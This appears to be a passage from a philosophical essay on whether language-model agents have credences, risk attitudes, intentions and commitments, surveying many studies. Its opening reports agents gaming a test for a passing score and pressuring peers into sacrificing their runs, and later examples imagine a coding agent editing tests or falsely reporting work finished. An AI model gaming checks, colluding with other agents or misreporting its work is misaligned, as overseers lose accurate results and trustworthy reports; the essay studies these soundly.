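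Shkolnikov considers the incident strong evidence of what the agents could do, but not of any goal of their own. The prompt gave them a task, and the harness kept calling the models and returning the results of their actions. This explains why they kept working, but doesn't fully explain what they worked towards. The test required them to solve the tasks in a particular way, but they pursued a passing score by other means. They also misunderstood how the scorer worked, so their behaviour makes more sense if we attribute to them a desire to pass and a false belief about what passing required.

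The agents' desire to pass could have come from reinforcement learning that rewarded high scores, or from the prompt, if they took an instruction to complete a test to mean that only the score mattered. The incident alone doesn't show which, because every agent was taking the test.

The agents' willingness to help one another is more surprising, since risking failure helps neither an agent's own task nor its score. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and was then apparently persuaded to run an experiment that would make it fail. But other agents had asked for such sacrifices, sometimes with considerable pressure, so the agent may simply have been following a new instruction.

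The sacrifices may also have been smaller than they seem, because an agent that expects to fail gives up very little by helping others. According to Wijk and colleagues, recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, and told at least one that it could no longer score anyway.

The motives themselves are somewhat uncertain. The investigators inferred them partly from the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the records. They didn't notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but weren't confident that they would have detected it.

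A simulation could test whether agents have a goal of helping their peers. Researchers could give an agent a task it can complete and let it discover, without being asked for help, that another agent needs information. If it repeatedly gave up a good chance of success to provide the information, neither its assigned task nor pressure from the group would explain why.

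## Do language models have degrees of belief, and do they choose by them?

In the earlier example, the coding agent should attempt the repair only if its credence that the repair will work is at least 60%, and otherwise ask the user. To find out whether a language model chooses this way, researchers have to identify its credence and then check whether its choices depend on that credence.

### Three places to look for a credence

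The simplest way to measure a model's degree of belief is to ask it for a probability. Suppose a model has just rewritten the date function and, when asked, gives a 70% chance that the new version is correct.

*Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) instead links belief to assent and assigns credences using only the network's next-token probabilities. A simple version would ask the model whether the function is correct and read off the probability of "yes". If "yes" has a probability of 0.96 and "no" has 0.02, then "yes" has 98% of their combined probability.

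The third place to look is the network's internal activity. Researchers could train a probe on the model's activity as it reads functions known to be correct or faulty, then apply the probe to the new function. The probe might, for example, give a probability of 55%.

Training can easily cause the first two numbers to differ. Suppose repairs like this one work 70% of the time, and developers reward the model for each correct yes-or-no answer. If the model says "yes" at random 70% of the time, it will be right in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), whereas if it always says "yes", it will be right in 70%. Training therefore pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1, even if something in the network still represents the chance of success as 70%.

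The probe's result has a different weakness. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most probes need labelled examples, which bring in information from outside the model. The 55% may therefore partly reflect what the researchers knew about their examples.

Hofweber and colleagues conclude that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others. For credences, violating these norms exposes someone to a Dutch book.

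### When is an internal state a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief:

- Accuracy: the state generally matches the truth on subjects the model can be expected to know about.
- Coherence: if the state represents a 70% chance that the function is correct, it also represents a 30% chance that it isn't.
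- Uniformity: the model represents beliefs about different subjects in the same way, so a probe trained on geography also works on code.
- Use: the state affects what the model does.

A probe can be accurate on its training examples because it has picked up something other than the model's beliefs, such as whether most people would agree with a statement, and then fail on other subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many internal structures to be roughly coherent, so checking for coherence doesn't solve this problem. It helps if a model represents beliefs the same way across subjects, because a probe can then find beliefs on subjects it wasn't trained on, but real models probably have this uniformity only to some degree.

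Use is harder to establish. In the maze study, for example, altering the model's represented position changed its moves only under narrow conditions.

Goldstein objects that beliefs should lead to action by way of desires, so even a state that meets all four standards may not satisfy him. An internal state representing a 70% chance of success could make a model more likely to output the word "probably" even if the model has no desires. We can test this objection by changing what is at stake while keeping the evidence the same. If a system combines beliefs with values, its choice should change while its credence stays the same.

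### Changing only the stakes

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, ran this test on six small models from the Gemma and Qwen families. They wrote 200 cases based on real data about such things as students, patients and machines. In one case, a student had passed none of nine courses, and the model had to decide whether to provide academic support. Unnecessary support cost 100, and failing to support a student who then dropped out cost 1,000. The lowest probability of dropping out at which support is the better choice is:

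threshold = cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

This gives 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. If the costs were reversed, the threshold would be 91%.

The researchers first asked the models for the probability without mentioning costs. In a new conversation, they described the same case with the costs and asked for both a probability and a decision. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Random choices would contradict it half the time.

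The costs also changed the probabilities, by the equivalent of 16 to 24 percentage points beyond what random sampling would explain. The cost of a student dropping out isn't evidence about whether she will drop out, so these models didn't keep their beliefs separate from their values.

The models did better when the prompt told them to estimate the probability, work out each action's payoffs and compare the expected values before deciding. Three of the larger models then contradicted their own probabilities in only 5 to 8% of decisions. This weakens Goldstein's objection as it applies to language agents that reason in writing. Such an agent's context contains a probability and a set of values, and changing the values changes the action as expected utility requires.

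Goldstein could reply that the model is only completing a calculation with values that someone else supplied, but supplied payoffs can organise what an agent does, just as a user's goal can. The more serious difficulty is that writing out the calculation didn't reliably keep the probabilities stable. They still moved by 10 to 27 points, so some agents reasoned correctly from a credence that the stakes had distorted.

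Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues also trained the models to keep their original probabilities and choose the action those probabilities implied. Both kinds of error fell, even on subjects that weren't in the training data. But some models trained to write out the calculation did worse than before when the payoffs took an unfamiliar form, so those models hadn't fully learned a general rule.

### Do decisions fit the stated probabilities?

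The researchers chose the payoffs in those experiments. Without stated payoffs, almost any single decision can be rational, because the model might value the outcomes in some unusual way. Yamin, Tang and colleagues found two tests that work no matter what the model values.

Their first test checks whether a model's stated probability contains everything its decisions reveal about the outcome. Suppose a model assigns each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease. It diagnoses the disease in 40 of them, of whom 20 have it, as do 10 of the other 60. The stated probability was right on average, but the model's decisions separated patients with a 50% risk from patients with a 17% risk. It must have used information that its stated probability left out.

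The second test is whether decisions move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. A model should be more likely to diagnose the disease when it gives a probability of 80% than when it gives 20%.

The researchers gave four models (GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout) four diagnostic tasks, asking for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but most of the failures were small. Using the decision along with the stated probability, rather than the probability alone, reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5 to 6% for the others. On the second test, nine combinations clearly moved in the right direction, and only Llama on one task clearly violated the requirement.

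Passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model holds the credence it states, because a sophisticated system could misreport its beliefs and still pass. The failures are more informative, because they show that these stated probabilities were usually relevant to the decisions but didn't fully capture what guided them.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a model's degree of belief as a hidden number that affects many of its answers, and work out the number that best explains them, rather than assuming it equals the probability the model states. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case, they asked for three probability judgements and 13 decisions, each with a different prompt.

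If a model has no stable credence, its answers to some of these prompts should be poor predictors of its answers to the rest. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from one group of answers predicted the others well, with scores mostly between 0.8 and 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5. Weaker models scored much lower. In the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of this predictive power, so asking such a model for its credence may be a good method.

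In 2025, Pal and colleagues tested whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs, according to Yamin, Tang and colleagues. The results suggested that models often don't act in line with their stated confidence. Smolin and Wilder made a stricter comparison by presenting the same choice in three ways. They told the model to act if the probability was above 33%, said that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that would gain two points or lose one. Someone who maximises expected points should need the same credence to act in all three cases. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept the bet than to act on the other instructions. These differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined closely.

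The size of a model's bet can also show how confident it is, which a yes-or-no answer does not. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly. Letting them bet a fictional currency made their predictions only slightly more accurate, but the size of their bets was a usable signal of confidence.

A credence may belong to a conversation as well as to a model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which reasoning came before. If an experimenter takes a probability from one conversation and a decision from another, some of the mismatch between them may come from comparing two context agents with different credences.

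### Paying for information

An agent's credences should also affect how much it will give up to learn more. Suppose the coding agent is 70% confident in its repair and can run a check that reveals whether it works. If the repair works, the agent gets a utility of 10, and if it doesn't, the agent can ask the user and get 6. The check raises expected utility from 7 to 8.8 (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6), so the agent should run it if doing so uses up less than 1.8 in utility. If the agent were 99% confident, the check would raise expected utility by only 0.06.

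*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models ask for help even when this is certain to lower their score. For an agent that cares only about its score, that can't be the best choice, whatever its degrees of belief. A model might instead value being right, or it might have learned to ask for help without taking the lower score into account.

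Models also have trouble choosing what to ask. In a game of twenty questions with 16 possible answers, a player can always finish in four questions by halving the possibilities each time. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) cites several studies in which language models asked worse questions than they could have, or lost track of what they had already learned.

Small models often fail to notice that they need information. In another experiment by Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, half of the prompts replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details. For those prompts, the models were supposed to identify what was missing and make no decision. Answering directly, they correctly identified whether a cost was missing, and which one, in only 11 to 43% of cases. After training, all six models did so in at least 85%.

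### Attitudes to risk

Two people with the same credences may still choose differently because one dislikes risk more. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured this aversion to risk in 12 models by asking them to choose between two investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies, and ended with "I choose Option", which the model had to complete with a single letter.

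For the seven open models, the researchers read the raw scores the network gave to "A" and "B" before softmax turned them into probabilities. They presented each pair in both orders to remove any preference for a position. If a portfolio's score is 3 points higher than its rival's when it comes first and 1 point higher when it comes second, the portfolio itself accounts for 2 points, and its position adds 1 when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second. For the five proprietary models, the researchers mostly had to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers.

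They tested six requirements, scoring each from 0 to 1:

| Requirement | What the model should do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Choose one of the options offered | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Treat two identical portfolios alike | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.00 |
| Transitivity | Avoid cycles among three portfolios | 0.86 to 1.00 |
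| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.00 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same relative odds for two portfolios when a clearly worse third one is added | 0.12 to 0.92 |

Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, the last requirement concerns how strongly a model favours one portfolio over another, so a model can fail it without reversing its ranking of the two.

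The position bias behind a low reflexivity score is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it can matter when they are only close in value. In the open models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was clearly better. It decided 14% of choices between a higher return and lower risk, and 42% of choices between portfolios that the researchers had matched in estimated value.

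Buchanan and Foster then estimated each model's aversion to risk, β, using the formula:

value = expected return − β × (standard deviation² + expected return²)

This is the expected utility of someone for whom a return of x is worth x − βx². A positive β means the person dislikes risk. All 12 models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 12% and 30%. At a β of 0.003, their values are 5.6 and 8.9, so the riskier one is better. At 0.011, they are 4.5 and 0.5, so the safer one is better.

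These attitudes weren't very stable. Llama 3.1 8B had a β of 0.009 with the original wording, but when the prompt listed the same facts more compactly, its β fell to 0.0002, making it almost indifferent to risk. When the researchers let four models reason before choosing, β fell in two and rose in the other two, and the bias towards a position grew stronger in all four. Some of these models are therefore better described as having a weak preference for safety than a fixed attitude to risk. Training can produce a more definite attitude. When the researchers trained Llama towards a β of 0.0045, they measured 0.00456 on new portfolios.

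### Which rule do the choices follow?

Under risk-weighted expected utility, an agent can give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would give them. For a gamble with two outcomes, the rule is:

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and the function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², a 70% chance of a repair worth 10 has a value of only 4.9, so the agent asks the user and gets 6.

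An agent that maximises expected utility might also ask, if it valued asking more highly. To distinguish the two agents, suppose there is a 50% chance that a colleague has already repaired the function, which is worth 10 whatever the agent decides. The expected-utility maximiser will make the same choice as before, because this possibility adds equally to both options. For the risk-weighted agent, asking is now worth 7 (6 + 0.25 × 4), while attempting the repair gives an 85% chance of 10, which is worth 7.2, so it switches from asking to attempting the repair.

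Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe human choices, measures gains and losses from a reference point and gives losses more weight. It also allows for people distorting probabilities. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard estimates for humans, in which a loss counts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Someone who weighs losses this way and has $10 will refuse an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10. But if the same person first loses the $10 and is then offered either $10 for certain or an even chance of $30 or nothing, they will gamble, although the final amounts are the same.

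If a model's choices depend on the order of the options or on irrelevant wording, none of these rules explains those choices. This often happens with small models answering directly, and with larger ones choosing between options of similar value.

The evidence suggests that the strongest models choose by something close to expected utility, at least when the prompt states the payoffs. Someone maximising expected points would need a credence of 33% to accept the bet that gains two points or loses one, while someone with the standard human aversion to losses would need about 55%, leaving aside any distortion of probabilities. The weaker models' reluctance to bet fits prospect theory better, but GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed threshold. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) finds effects like those of prospect theory in language models, but they depend on how the scenario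 is described. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports that decisions become unstable when the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge.

The evidence is less clear when the model has to supply the values itself. The open models' portfolio choices fit the expected utility formula well, but Buchanan and Foster didn't compare that formula with the other rules. Their prompts also gave no probabilities for particular gains or losses, so the choices can't show whether a model distorts probabilities or is especially averse to losses. Gambles like the one with the colleague's repair could distinguish these rules, if the model's answers stay the same when the options are swapped.

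## What does commitment add to preference?

Suppose ten places in a program use the date function, and a coding agent has ten copies of itself edit them simultaneously. A count of days can include the last day or leave it out, and either convention works if all ten places follow it. The copies have the same preferences, know the same facts and maximise expected utility perfectly. But nothing favours one convention over the other, and knowing more about dates wouldn't change that. If each copy picks at random, the chance that all ten agree is 1 in 512 (2 × (1/2)^10).

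The copies need a decision that each can rely on the others to follow. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people need such decisions even when they act alone. They don't have time to work out the best action at every moment, and much of what they do today is useful only if they do something particular tomorrow. He held that intentions meet this need and that we can't reduce them to beliefs and desires.

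### What an intention does

Someone who wants to play basketball this afternoon may still be weighing it against her work. According to Bratman, once she intends to play, she has settled the question and normally stops weighing the options. Similarly, the coding agent's preference for correcting the leap-year rule is a reason to correct it, but the agent may still be considering whether to ask the user instead. Once it intends to correct the rule, it has settled that question, so it can tell the user what to expect and plan the rest of its work around the correction.

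An intention also resists reconsideration. During the repair, the agent will notice many things that bear slightly on its choice, such as a slow test or a critical comment about the function. If it reconsidered each time, it might never finish. It should keep the intention unless it finds a good reason to reconsider.

Once the agent intends to correct the function, it has to work out how. This includes finding out which years are leap years (2000 was, 1900 wasn't), which other functions rely on the old rule, and what to edit first. It wouldn't need to do any of this if it merely preferred a correct function. If it can't find the means, it may give up the intention. It would be irrational only if it kept the intention and ignored the means.

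Finally, an intention rules out conflicting options. The agent planned to leave the tests alone, so when the correction breaks two other functions at step 40, it considers only ways to repair those functions. If it compared all its options afresh, it might choose to edit the test, but the plan excludes that option.

### Keeping several plans open

Bratman thought that we shouldn't intend two things we know we can't both do. He imagined someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand. The games are linked so that she can hit the target in either game but not both, and her best strategy is to aim at both targets. Bratman concluded that she doesn't intend to hit either target, although she is trying to hit each.

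Richard Holton's *Bibliography* summarises an alternative, on which the agent has two partial intentions. A partial intention relates to a full one roughly as a partial belief relates to a full belief. *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, a review of Holton's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses his example of someone who has to clear away a fallen tree and may have several plans for doing so, none of them certain to work.

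The coding agent could do the same by working on two copies of the program. In one, it corrects the leap-year rule, and this has a 70% chance of success. In the other, it replaces the function with one from a standard library, and this has a 50% chance. Only one version can go into the finished program. If the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 85% (1 − 0.3 × 0.5).

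The agent with two partial intentions has decided to try both repairs, so it installs the library and also traces the faulty rule. An undecided agent might do neither until it knows which repair is better. But the agent with partial intentions still can't base later plans on either repair, so it shouldn't promise the user that the finished program will use the library.

In an alternative description raised by the review, the agent has a single conditional plan, such as using the library if the correction fails. This description fits well when the agent tries one repair after the other, but less naturally when it works on both at once, before knowing whether either has failed.

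Goldstein's earlier paper *A Preface Paradox for Intention* argues that intentions come in degrees that follow the rules of probability. An intention's degree depends on how far someone has the dispositions that go with a full intention. Since the two repairs exclude each other, the degrees of the agent's intentions to complete them can't add up to more than 1. Yet the agent may work on each as hard as it would if there were no alternative. Goldstein could reply that each intention is weaker in another respect, because the agent can't rely on it when planning.

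### Three ways to face a later choice

A plan is most useful when an agent expects to want something else later. Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing makes sailors want to stay on their island for ever. Suppose he gives a value of 10 to hearing them freely and sailing home, 8 to hearing them while tied to the mast, which is humiliating, and 0 to staying. He knows that once he hears the song, he will want to stay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways of making such a choice:

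| Chooser | Reasoning | Result | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Treats every course as possible and sets off on the best | Sails free, then yields | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Works out what he will later choose, then picks the best course that remains | Has the crew tie him to the mast | 8 |
| Resolute | Picks the best course and keeps to it | Sails free and continues home | 10 |

Ulysses can get the 10 only if he can keep to his plan. If he thinks he has a 70% chance of doing so, sailing free is worth only 7 and he should choose the mast. The two options are equally good at 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't consider Ulysses a proper case for resolute choice, because the song changes what he wants. Defenders of resolute choice usually have in mind agents whose values stay the same but who violate the independence axiom.

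The risk-weighted coding agent from the earlier example, which gives bad outcomes extra weight, is one of these. While there was a 50% chance that a colleague had already repaired the function, attempting the repair was worth 7.2 to the agent and asking the user was worth 7, so it planned to attempt the repair. If it then learns that the colleague has done nothing, the attempt is worth only 4.9 and asking is worth 6. It now prefers to ask, although its values haven't changed and it allowed for this possibility from the start. A naive agent would plan to attempt the repair but then ask instead. A sophisticated agent would foresee this change and would give up as much as 0.2 in utility to have someone block its messages to the user. A resolute agent would attempt the repair as planned, without giving up any utility to have its messages blocked.

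Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He argued that a resolute agent does better by its own standards, because it carries out the plan it ranked highest and doesn't have to spend resources on restraints. He also rejected the assumption that an agent should evaluate its remaining options as if it had never made a plan. In the repair example, an expected-utility maximiser doesn't need this defence, because it prefers to attempt the repair both before and after it hears about the colleague.

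### Can an agent act against its present preference?

Once the risk-weighted agent knows that the function still needs repair, it ranks asking above attempting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing the attempt anyway seems to contradict the idea of a preference. If the agent cares about keeping to its plans, that should already count among the things it values. If keeping to the plan is worth an extra 2, the attempt is worth 6.9, and the agent prefers it to asking.

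*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) makes the objection harder to avoid. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention, you will get the money in the morning, hours before you would drink, and you are then free to change your mind.

Suppose the money is worth 10 to you and the illness is worth -1. By the afternoon, you would end up with 9 if you drank and 10 if you didn't, so you would have no reason to drink. The million dollars gives you an excellent reason to intend at midnight to drink, but you know then that you will have no reason to do it, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

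David Gauthier defended keeping commitments in such cases, in a passage that Mintoff quotes in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*. He held that it can be rational to keep a commitment even when another act now looks better, provided you expect to end up better off than if you had never made the commitment. Drinking the toxin meets this condition, because it leaves you with 9 rather than the 0 you would have without the intention. If the toxin turned out to do harm worth 12, drinking would leave you at −2, so you could refuse. Critics can still ask why a comparison with a past you can't change should make you drink.

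Bratman distinguished the toxin case from ordinary temptation by asking whether the agent would later regret giving up the plan. Someone who breaks a diet may well regret it the next morning, but someone who keeps the million dollars without drinking the toxin won't. This test supports sticking to a plan despite a passing temptation, but it doesn't require anyone to drink the toxin.

Temptation often changes people's judgement of what is best as well as their desires, so a person who keeps a resolution may seem to act against her own judgement. Holton's alternative reply is that she can rationally decline to reconsider both what to do and what would be best. She then doesn't make the contrary judgement, though she would if she thought about it again. Holton therefore treats weakness of will as giving up intentions too readily, which people can do even when they act on their current judgement.

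If the coding agent doesn't compare editing the test with repairing the function at step 40, it may never form a preference for editing. Holton's reply works only if a preference is a ranking the agent makes. If a preference is just a pattern of choices, an agent that keeps to its plan prefers keeping to it, and commitment is one more preference. This preference is still unusual because it depends on what the agent decided earlier as well as on the results it can still bring about.

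### When neither option is better

In the earlier example, the coding agent had no preference between a clear version of the date function and a fast one, and a spelling mistake in the clear version didn't make it prefer the fast one. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that options can be "on a par" in this way, meaning that we can compare them but neither is better and they aren't equally good. If they were equally good, a small flaw in one would make the other better. A choice between two very different careers may be like this.

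Chang argues that when the reasons for each option leave the choice open, a person can create a further reason by committing herself to one of them. Picking at random creates no such reason. Suppose the coding agent picks the clear version at random, and someone then makes the fast version slightly faster. The agent still has no preference, so it could switch. If it had committed itself to clarity, it would have a reason to stay with the clear version, and probably to favour clarity in the next function too.

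Chang allows commitments to create reasons only when the other reasons don't settle what to do, so nobody could make it reasonable to edit a correct test just by resolving to do so. Without this limit, people could give themselves reasons to do anything.

A sceptic could say that the agent has merely acquired a preference for clarity. To an observer, it would look much like an agent that chose at random once and then stayed consistent. But Chang's account concerns what justifies the later choices. The committed agent can cite its own decision as a reason for them, which the other agent can't do because its first choice was an accident.

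### Resolute choice or continuation?

A language model that samples an answer and then stays consistent with it resembles both of these agents. Goldstein compares it with a resolute chooser who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. After choosing A over B and B over C, this person chooses A over C despite preferring C. Goldstein asks whether the model's first answers give it coherent preferences for the rest of the conversation, or whether its preferences stay incoherent and its earlier choices keep it from acting on the one that conflicts with them.

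The answer depends partly on whether the agent is the model or the context agent, meaning the model within one conversation. If the model chooses C over A in a new conversation, the model still has the conflicting tendency. But a different context agent made that choice, so it doesn't show that the first context agent preferred C.

Neither reading is enough for resolute choice in McClennen's sense, which requires an agent to compare whole courses of action and adopt one. A model that has answered questions about A and B and about B and C hasn't adopted a plan about A and C. It may only be avoiding a contradiction, much as a model that has written that February has 30 days might repeat the mistake later.

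A coding agent that compares its options and then writes a plan is a better candidate for commitment. Suppose it would often edit the test at step 40 without the plan in its context, but rarely does so with the plan there. The plan affects what the agent does, but it might work as a decision the agent has made, as an instruction, or as a hint about which repair is best. An experimenter could present the same words as another agent's plan for that agent's copy of the program. If they have just as much effect, it doesn't seem to matter that the agent made the decision itself.

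The agent may be committed even if it only continues a text, since a person's memory of a decision also affects her later behaviour through some mechanism. If the written plan settles what the agent will do, is not easily reconsidered, prompts the agent to find means and rules out conflicting options, then continuing the text may be how the agent carries out its intention.

Some philosophers think that intending to do something includes believing that one will do it. On that view, a model that correctly predicts its own next steps might meet part of the definition of intention. *Planning on a Prior Intention* defends the opposing view that an intention isn't a kind of belief. If that is right, a model that only predicts its next steps would be further from intending them.

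In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) points out that a language model may reason fluently without keeping durable commitments. Ferreira adds that an intention can lie dormant for a long time, so the agent also has to recognise when to act on it. For example, the coding agent might promise to update the user manual after the repair and still have that promise in its context when the test passes, but then report that it has finished without updating the manual.

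### Fleig-Goldstein's test

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a way to detect a system's commitment to a norm without identifying its beliefs or desires. Like Keshet, he thinks responsibility requires commitments, but in his view they show in behaviour. Commitment takes more than a disposition to comply, because people break norms they are committed to. Someone committed to a norm must also be prepared to accept criticism and try to do better.

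The test for commitment starts with a goal, such as leaving the tests alone while repairing the function, and the system's constraints, which are the facts about it that limit how well it does. The experimenter then changes the constraints. She might shorten the system's context, add a misleading comment or provide a better debugging tool. If the system changes its methods so that it still does as well as its constraints allow, it has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity towards the goal. He argues that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for commitment.

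Sticking to a goal when circumstances change is little evidence of commitment if the change doesn't make the goal harder to pursue. For example, staying vegan in both Portland and Berlin shows little commitment if it is equally easy in both cities. Similarly, a coding agent shows little commitment by coping with a renamed function, because the new name makes its task no harder.

Fleig-Goldstein measures the strength of a commitment by the constraints under which it fails. Suppose one agent edits the test only when it is about to run out of time, and another also edits it when a comment misleads it. The first is more strongly committed, because the second fails under the same constraint and one more. If a third agent fails only when a comment misleads it, we can't rank it against the first.

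The test can also distinguish a weak commitment to a norm from a commitment to a norm that has exceptions. Two vegans starving on a desert island might both eat meat. The first believes it is wrong, while the second believes survival is a legitimate exception. A drug that increased their determination might stop the first from eating meat, but it wouldn't change what the second did.

Fleig-Goldstein concludes that current language models have real but limited commitments. For example, GPT-3 would often accept a user's false claim that 3 + 3 = 7, whereas GPT-4 kept to 6. An example of the limits is that some image generators repeatedly apologise for drawing an elephant in a room that should contain none, and then draw another. The arithmetic example is weak evidence of commitment, because GPT-4 may have been more certain of the answer or have had more training to resist false corrections.

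One objection is that the test is too easy to pass. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a smart toaster would be committed to toasting bread if it worked when unplugged, fetched bread from the bread box and ordered more online when the box was empty. He thinks such commitments are much weaker than ours and not enough for responsibility.

The test is worse at distinguishing commitment from preference. An ideal agent that compared all its options afresh at every step would adapt perfectly to every change in its constraints, so it would pass without ever forming a plan. Fleig-Goldstein argues that the capacity he describes is also sufficient for planning in Bratman's sense. He could reply that any real agent has limited time and memory, so it would need stable plans to keep doing its best. That may be true, but the test would then detect the plans only indirectly.

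The choice between clear and fast code would be a more direct test. An experimenter could let the agent choose one before it has written anything, so that switching wastes no work, and then make the rejected version slightly more attractive. If the agent had no preference and chose again from scratch, it would switch in about half of the runs, whereas a committed agent would usually stay with its first choice.

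## How long should an agent hold to a plan when the facts change?

A coding agent that has chosen clear code over fast code may be showing commitment if it keeps to that choice when someone makes the fast version slightly faster, but it is defective if it also keeps building a feature that nobody wants. Bratman allowed an agent to reconsider a plan when it has a good reason, but anyone building an agent has to decide which reasons count and how often the agent should check for them. From about 1990, AI researchers made rules for reconsidering plans precise enough to program, and tested some of them in simulated worlds.

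### Conditions for giving up

In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, described commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Their basic notion is the persistent goal:

P-GOAL(p) = GOAL(LATER p) ∧ BEL(¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER p))

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", □ means "always from now on", and BEL stands for what the agent believes. BEFORE means the first thing happens before the second, if the second happens at all. In words, the agent believes p isn't true yet, has the goal of p becoming true, and won't drop this goal until it believes that p is true or never will be.

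If the coding agent has a persistent goal for the date test to pass, it can't stop just because the work is slow or another task looks more attractive. But these conditions concern only what the agent believes. If it misreads an error message as a pass, it can stop without breaking its commitment, even though the function is still wrong.

Cohen and Levesque call this kind of commitment fanatical. They also define a relativized commitment, which the agent may drop when it believes some further condition holds, such as that the user has changed her mind.

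In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Rao and Georgeff developed a wider range of policies. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) design represents an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions separately. They picture the future as a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. Its goals correspond to some of the branches it believes are possible, and its intentions correspond to the ones it has committed to trying. An agent needn't intend everything it expects. Someone who intends to have a tooth filled may be sure that it will hurt without intending the pain, so if it doesn't hurt, her plan hasn't failed.

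Suppose a user asks the coding agent to add a countdown of the days until each invoice is due. The agent corrects the date function, which the countdown needs, and starts on the display. Halfway through, the user writes that customers no longer want a countdown. Rao and Georgeff's three policies give different results:

| Policy | The agent keeps its intention until it... | After the user's message |
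|---|---|---|
| Blind | believes it has succeeded | It finishes the countdown |
| Single-minded | believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes it can | It finishes the countdown, because it still can |
| Open-minded | believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | It stops, if the message removes its goal |

If the invoices had no due dates, nobody could build the countdown. The blind agent would carry on, but the single-minded agent would stop once it realised the countdown was impossible. The open-minded agent would also stop, because Rao and Georgeff don't allow an agent to have a goal it believes it can't achieve.

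Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blind agent can drop its intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so they can prove that it will eventually believe this. A real agent with an impossible task could meet these conditions only by deceiving itself into believing it had succeeded. To prove that the agent actually succeeds, they add the assumption that its beliefs are true, which they admit real agents often can't satisfy.

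The open-minded policy seems best for the cancelled countdown, but it works only if the agent's goal depends on what the user wants. If training has given the agent the goal of passing tests, and there is already a test for the countdown, the cancellation may not change that goal. The agent would then finish the countdown and still be following the open-minded policy.

Rao and Georgeff also suggest a mixed policy, open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such an agent would stop building the countdown when the user cancelled it. Until then, it wouldn't abandon its way of building it just because another way looked slightly better.

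### Intentions that depend on one another

An agent usually has several intentions and must fit them into a schedule. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (Van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a household robot called Bobby. The first version of Bobby drops its current task when it gets a new order, so it never finishes anything. The second puts off shopping for dinner until just before the shop closes, is delayed by an open bridge and comes home with no food. The third can make a schedule but can't change it. When someone tells it to clean the house at noon, it cleans for three hours and misses its shopping trip at two.

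Van Zee and colleagues propose keeping a database of intentions, each with a time, alongside the agent's beliefs. An agent may intend an action without knowing whether the conditions for it will hold, as long as it doesn't believe they won't. Bobby can therefore plan dinner before it knows whether the guests are coming, but has to drop the plan if it learns they aren't.

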